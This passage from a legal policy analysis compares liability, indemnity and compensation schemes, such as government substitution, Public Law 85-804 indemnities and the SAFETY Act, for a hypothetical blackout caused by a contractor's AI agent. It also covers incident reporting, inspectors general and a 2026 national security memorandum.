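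The plaintiffs in that case recovered nothing. Once the United States had replaced the contractors as defendant, the courts dismissed all the claims under *Feres* and the exceptions for discretionary functions, combatant activities and foreign countries. The plaintiffs objected that Congress had taken their property, but Anderson held that nobody has a vested right in a tort claim before final judgment. A Congressional Research Service (2007) report calls the arrangement a "prohibition of suits by victims of atomic testing", a harsh but accurate description of the result. The statute also applied to suits already pending, so Congress could pass a similar law for D after the blackout.

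Substitution worked differently for the swine flu vaccine. In 1976 manufacturers could not get insurance for a national vaccination campaign, so Congress made the United States the only defendant. Victims could still seek compensation under any legal theory that local law allowed against a manufacturer, including strict liability, and the government waived its immunity for discretionary functions. The government could also recover its payments from negligent manufacturers, so they still had a reason to take care.

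The argument for substitution is weaker for D than it was for the bomb contractors, because D trains its model for many customers and mostly without government supervision. A model that D built in a government laboratory, on A's orders, would be closer to the contractors' case.

### Indemnity for unusually hazardous work

Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, the contractor is still the defendant, but the government can pay the costs. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for contracts, sets out the details.

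D would have to apply to A's contracting officer for indemnity, define the risk and list all its insurance. Under the FAR's *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, the officer must state in the recommendation that the indemnity would help national defence, that the possible liability exceeds the protection reasonably available, and that D complies with the government's safety requirements. A senior official then decides in writing whether to grant it.

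After the blackout, the victims would sue D, and the government could take over D's defence. Under the clause in the FAR's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), the government pays what insurance doesn't on claims for death, injury, and property damage or loss of use. It can pay the victims directly, and the clause sets no limit on the amount. But the agency head must first find the amount "just and reasonable", so a court judgment against D does not by itself determine what the government pays.

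The definition of the risk matters most. If D and A had listed only "cyberattack by a hostile state", the indemnity would not cover an agent that misread a sensor. If D's model reaches the military inside an integrator's product, D may also have to get its indemnity through the integrator, which can pass it on only with the contracting officer's written approval. Tillipman adds that many military AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the FAR, so D might have to negotiate the whole clause itself.

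Even if D's directors cause the harm through wilful misconduct, the indemnity excludes only the government's own claims and damage to D's property. The government still pays the victims' claims. This protects victims but removes most of D's financial reason to avoid hurting them.

Insurance requirements and civil penalties could restore some of that reason. An agency head may require the contractor to keep a suitable amount of insurance or other financial protection, according to the text of the regulation on SamSearch, a site for government contractors. The indemnity probably would not cover civil penalties, such as those in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because a penalty is not a claim for death, injury or property damage.

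The government seems to rarely refuse contractors extraordinary help, and to have trouble estimating what that help will cost. Under this law, the Defense Department approved 45 extraordinary contract actions and refused 5 in 1994 (Congressional Record, 1995). It approved 35 and refused 2 in 1995 (Congressional Record, 1996), and approved 45 and refused 3 in 1996 (Congressional Record, 1997). These totals include actions other than indemnities, and contractors with weak cases may never have applied. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Army had reported a potential cost of zero for indemnity clauses at 18 ammunition plants because it could not determine the real cost. A similar entry for D would leave out an expected loss of up to $60 million a year.

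The engineering company KBR had an indemnity for its work restoring Iraq's oil industry. POGO's *Army Ordered to Pay KBR's Legal Expenses* reports that when people sued KBR over exposure to toxic chemicals, a contract appeals board ordered the Army to reimburse more than $30 million in legal costs. Representative Earl Blumenauer had warned that the contract might remove "incentives for the contractor to behave responsibly", according to Inside Defense. KBR replied that the Army had been responsible for providing a site free of hazards. The suits went ahead with KBR as the defendant, which is the main advantage of indemnity over substitution for establishing the facts.

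### A cap for anti-terrorism technology

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security reviews the product before granting either of two levels of protection. A "designation" caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and bars punitive damages. A "certification" adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence. Victims can defeat that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

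The review is a strength, because the department must find that a product works as intended and is safe to use before certifying it. But nobody compensates victims for losses above the cap. If terrorists tricked a designated version of D's agent into cutting the power, and the department had required $2 billion of insurance, the victims could collect $2 billion from D's insurer but would have no claim on the Treasury for the other $58 billion.

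The act would not apply to either version of the blackout described so far, because nobody attacked anyone and it covers only incidents that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines to be terrorism. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM invoked the act because its security contractor had a certification. The Secretary had made no such determination, and MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million, so the law has almost no record in court.

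### Fixed payments instead of damages

Three years after the atomic test plaintiffs lost in the Ninth Circuit, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. Claimants had to show that they had developed a listed disease and had lived in a listed area, taken part in a test or worked with uranium. They did not have to prove that anyone was careless or that radiation had caused their illness. By 2024 the programme had paid about $2.6 billion to roughly 40,000 claimants.

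The programme was simple to run, but Congress did not create it until 27 years after atmospheric testing ended. It excluded people who had lived near the first test, in New Mexico, until 2025, when Congress revived the lapsed programme and expanded it. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up other claims over the same exposure.

The Foreign Claims Act lets military claims officers pay local people for damage that US forces cause abroad outside combat. A typical case is an army truck hitting a pedestrian. Nobody can appeal the officers' decision to a court. For harm caused in combat, commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could make condolence payments, which expressed sympathy without admitting fault. Since 2019 Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments, but victims have no right to them.

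| Scheme | Who can receive money | Usual maximum | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Exposure Compensation Act | People with a listed disease who lived downwind, took part in tests or worked with uranium | $100,000 since 2025, previously $50,000 to $100,000 | About $2.6 billion by 2024 |
| Foreign Claims Act | Inhabitants of foreign countries harmed outside combat | $100,000, or more with higher approval | The military refused many claims from Iraq because the harm arose in combat |
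| Condolence and similar payments | Civilians harmed in combat, at a commander's discretion | $2,500 for a death in Iraq and Afghanistan | About $31 million in fiscal years 2003 to 2006 |

Paying $100,000 to the family of each of the 120 people who died in the blackout would come to $12 million, or 0.02% of the total loss. Condolence payments would come to $300,000. Such schemes can help a family quickly, but these amounts are too small to replace damages or to influence D or A. The schemes also reveal little, because the claims office only needs to know who was hurt.

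The government can choose to pay more. In 1996, four years after the courts rejected the families' claims over Iran Air 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian passengers, without admitting legal liability. Families received $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each other victim. The money came from a diplomatic settlement between two governments, so the victims of a less prominent disaster could not count on anything similar.

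### Paying for lawful harm in war

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, would turn such payments into an obligation. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander may lawfully launch an attack that kills civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacking state owes the victims' families nothing. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes an international system in which states would pay for the harm they cause civilians in armed conflict, whether or not they broke the law.

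Crootof had earlier applied the idea to autonomous weapons, where the gap is easiest to see. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a bus as a troop carrier, and a commander reasonably relies on it. Nobody meant to hit civilians, so there may be no war crime, and the state may have broken no other rule. Under her proposal the state would still pay, which would give it a reason to buy more accurate models even if the law did not require them.

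The largest obstacle is persuading states to agree, because those that fight most often would pay the most. Critics can also object that a fixed price would let a rich state treat civilian deaths as an ordinary expense. An enemy might hide among civilians to increase the compensation a state owes. In a war with several armies, it can be impossible to prove whose shell hit a house.

The objection about price is less persuasive than it looks, because paying would not make an unlawful attack lawful, and attackers now pay no compensation for many lawful attacks. The objection about an enemy who hides among civilians is more serious, though a treaty could make that enemy pay part of the compensation. None of this makes the major powers likely to agree, but one country could adopt the rule for its own forces by making condolence payments a right and raising the amounts.

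Crootof's proposal would not cover a peacetime blackout at home. Her argument still applies, because A's decision to let the agent act without approval might be lawful and yet freeze 120 people.

### What Memorandum 11 requires

If damages don't make A careful, its own rules have to. The main American document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems are reliable, robust and controllable.

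Officials had 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems and update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The existing directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It concerns weapons, so it would not cover an agent that runs a power network. Officials also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and the government would publish these methods "where appropriate".

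The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable in a paragraph about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not assign anyone responsibility for an accident like the blackout. Its definition of "AI incident response" includes technical malfunctions, but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex may. The public text does not require agencies to report incidents to victims or outsiders, and under the last clause nobody can enforce the memorandum in court.

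It also requires the agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. D therefore couldn't install an urgent repair on its own or keep a secret switch to stop the agent. There are good reasons for that rule in a war, but it makes A's own controls more important.

The memorandum replaced one from October 2024, which required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact uses. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC says the new text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. For accidents, it matters more what the new testing methods require and whether anybody outside A can check that A follows them.

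### Tests, inspectors and judges with clearance

A test protects the public only if someone can act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal for compulsory federal testing before a model's release because the testing body could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. An executive order of 2 June, which Forrest (2026) describes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, goes less far, setting up a voluntary 30-day review with benchmarks that may be secret. For a system like A's, an official who doesn't answer to the project's managers should have the power to refuse permission.

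Inspectors general are the obvious people to investigate afterwards. They work inside an agency, can demand its records and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. An internal inquiry can also help victims. According to the Supreme Court, the Army's investigation gave Hencely much of his case against Fluor, including the finding that the company had shown "unreasonable complacency" in supervising its workers. But an inspector general can't award compensation, and the Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive matters if he tells Congress why. Inspectors general's independence is also fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later held that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

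Courts can handle secret evidence without dismissing the case. In British civil suits, a judge can hold a closed hearing at which a lawyer with security clearance, called a special advocate, represents the claimant's interests. The advocate sees the evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the claimant. This is a serious handicap, since the claimant may know something that would disprove the government's account, but it is still better than dismissing the suit. American law has detailed procedures for classified evidence in criminal trials but no equivalent statute for civil ones, so Congress would have to create one for AI catastrophes.

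Incident reports have to reach someone who can compare them. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of its four reporting triggers require no actual harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post. But a developer whose model runs on a classified network may never learn of an incident. A should therefore have to report incidents too, and send a copy to D's cleared staff so that they can fix the model.

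The Air Force runs two investigations after a serious plane crash, and this approach would suit AI well. One board investigates in confidence to prevent future crashes, and witnesses can speak freely because the Air Force doesn't use their statements to punish them. A separate board collects evidence for a public report that families and courts can use. If the agent were investigated this way, the first inquiry would encourage D's engineers to be frank, and the second would give the victims an account of what had happened without disclosing everything the engineers had said.

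### Three packages for A's blackout

Suppose Congress chooses among a bare exemption, government substitution and supplier liability with an indemnity. As before, assume the law could make somebody pay for the whole $60 billion. D can pay at most $30 billion. D's precaution costs $20 million a year, and A's costs $7 million.

Under the **bare exemption**, the victims bear the whole loss, and neither D nor A has a financial reason to act.

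Under **government substitution**, the result depends on which statute Congress copies. If it copies the atomic testing statute, the victims must prove negligence and avoid every exception, including the one that probably protects A's policy of acting without human approval. D owes nothing whether or not they succeed. If Congress copies the swine flu statute and combines it with strict liability for harm from D's model, the Treasury pays $60 billion and can recover up to $30 billion from D if D was careless. D then takes its precaution if the government can prove carelessness in more than two-thirds of cases. That threshold is the same as in an ordinary negligence suit, but the victims don't have to wait for the proof.

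Under **supplier liability with an indemnity**, D is strictly liable. Suppose A requires it to carry $2 billion of insurance at a fair price. The insurer pays $2 billion and the Treasury pays $58 billion. Taking the precaution cuts D's premium from $2 million a year to $1 million, far too little to justify spending $20 million.

The government could fix this by charging for the indemnity. A fair fee for $58 billion of cover would be $58 million a year without D's precaution and $29 million with it. The precaution would then save D $30 million a year in fees and premiums combined, so D would take it. D would include the fee in the price it charges A, so A would again be $5 million a year better off taking its own precaution.

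| Package | Who pays the $60 billion | Does D have a reason to spend $20 million? | Does A have a reason to spend $7 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare exemption | Victims | No | No |
| Substitution, atomic testing version | Victims if an exception applies or they can't prove negligence, otherwise the Treasury | No | Very little |
| Substitution, swine flu version | Treasury, which can recover up to $30 billion from a careless D | Yes, if carelessness is provable in more than two cases in three | Very little |
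| Liability with a free indemnity | Insurer $2 billion, Treasury $58 billion | No | Very little |
| Liability with an indemnity fee based on risk | Insurer $2 billion, Treasury $58 billion | Yes | Yes, if the saving reaches its budget |

A has little reason to act in the middle rows because the Treasury's payments barely touch the agency's own budget. A yearly charge would.

Nobody could calculate the fee exactly, but the government can change behaviour without the exact figure. The discount for taking a precaution only has to exceed the precaution's cost, so $21 million would be enough for D and $8 million for A. Engineers can estimate that cost far more easily than anyone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

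The discount depends on an inspector with clearance, and once there is one, Congress could also order both precautions. An order is safer for a simple measure like having an officer approve large shutdowns. A fee is more useful for D's training and testing, where D may know a cheaper way to reduce the risk than any the government would think to require.
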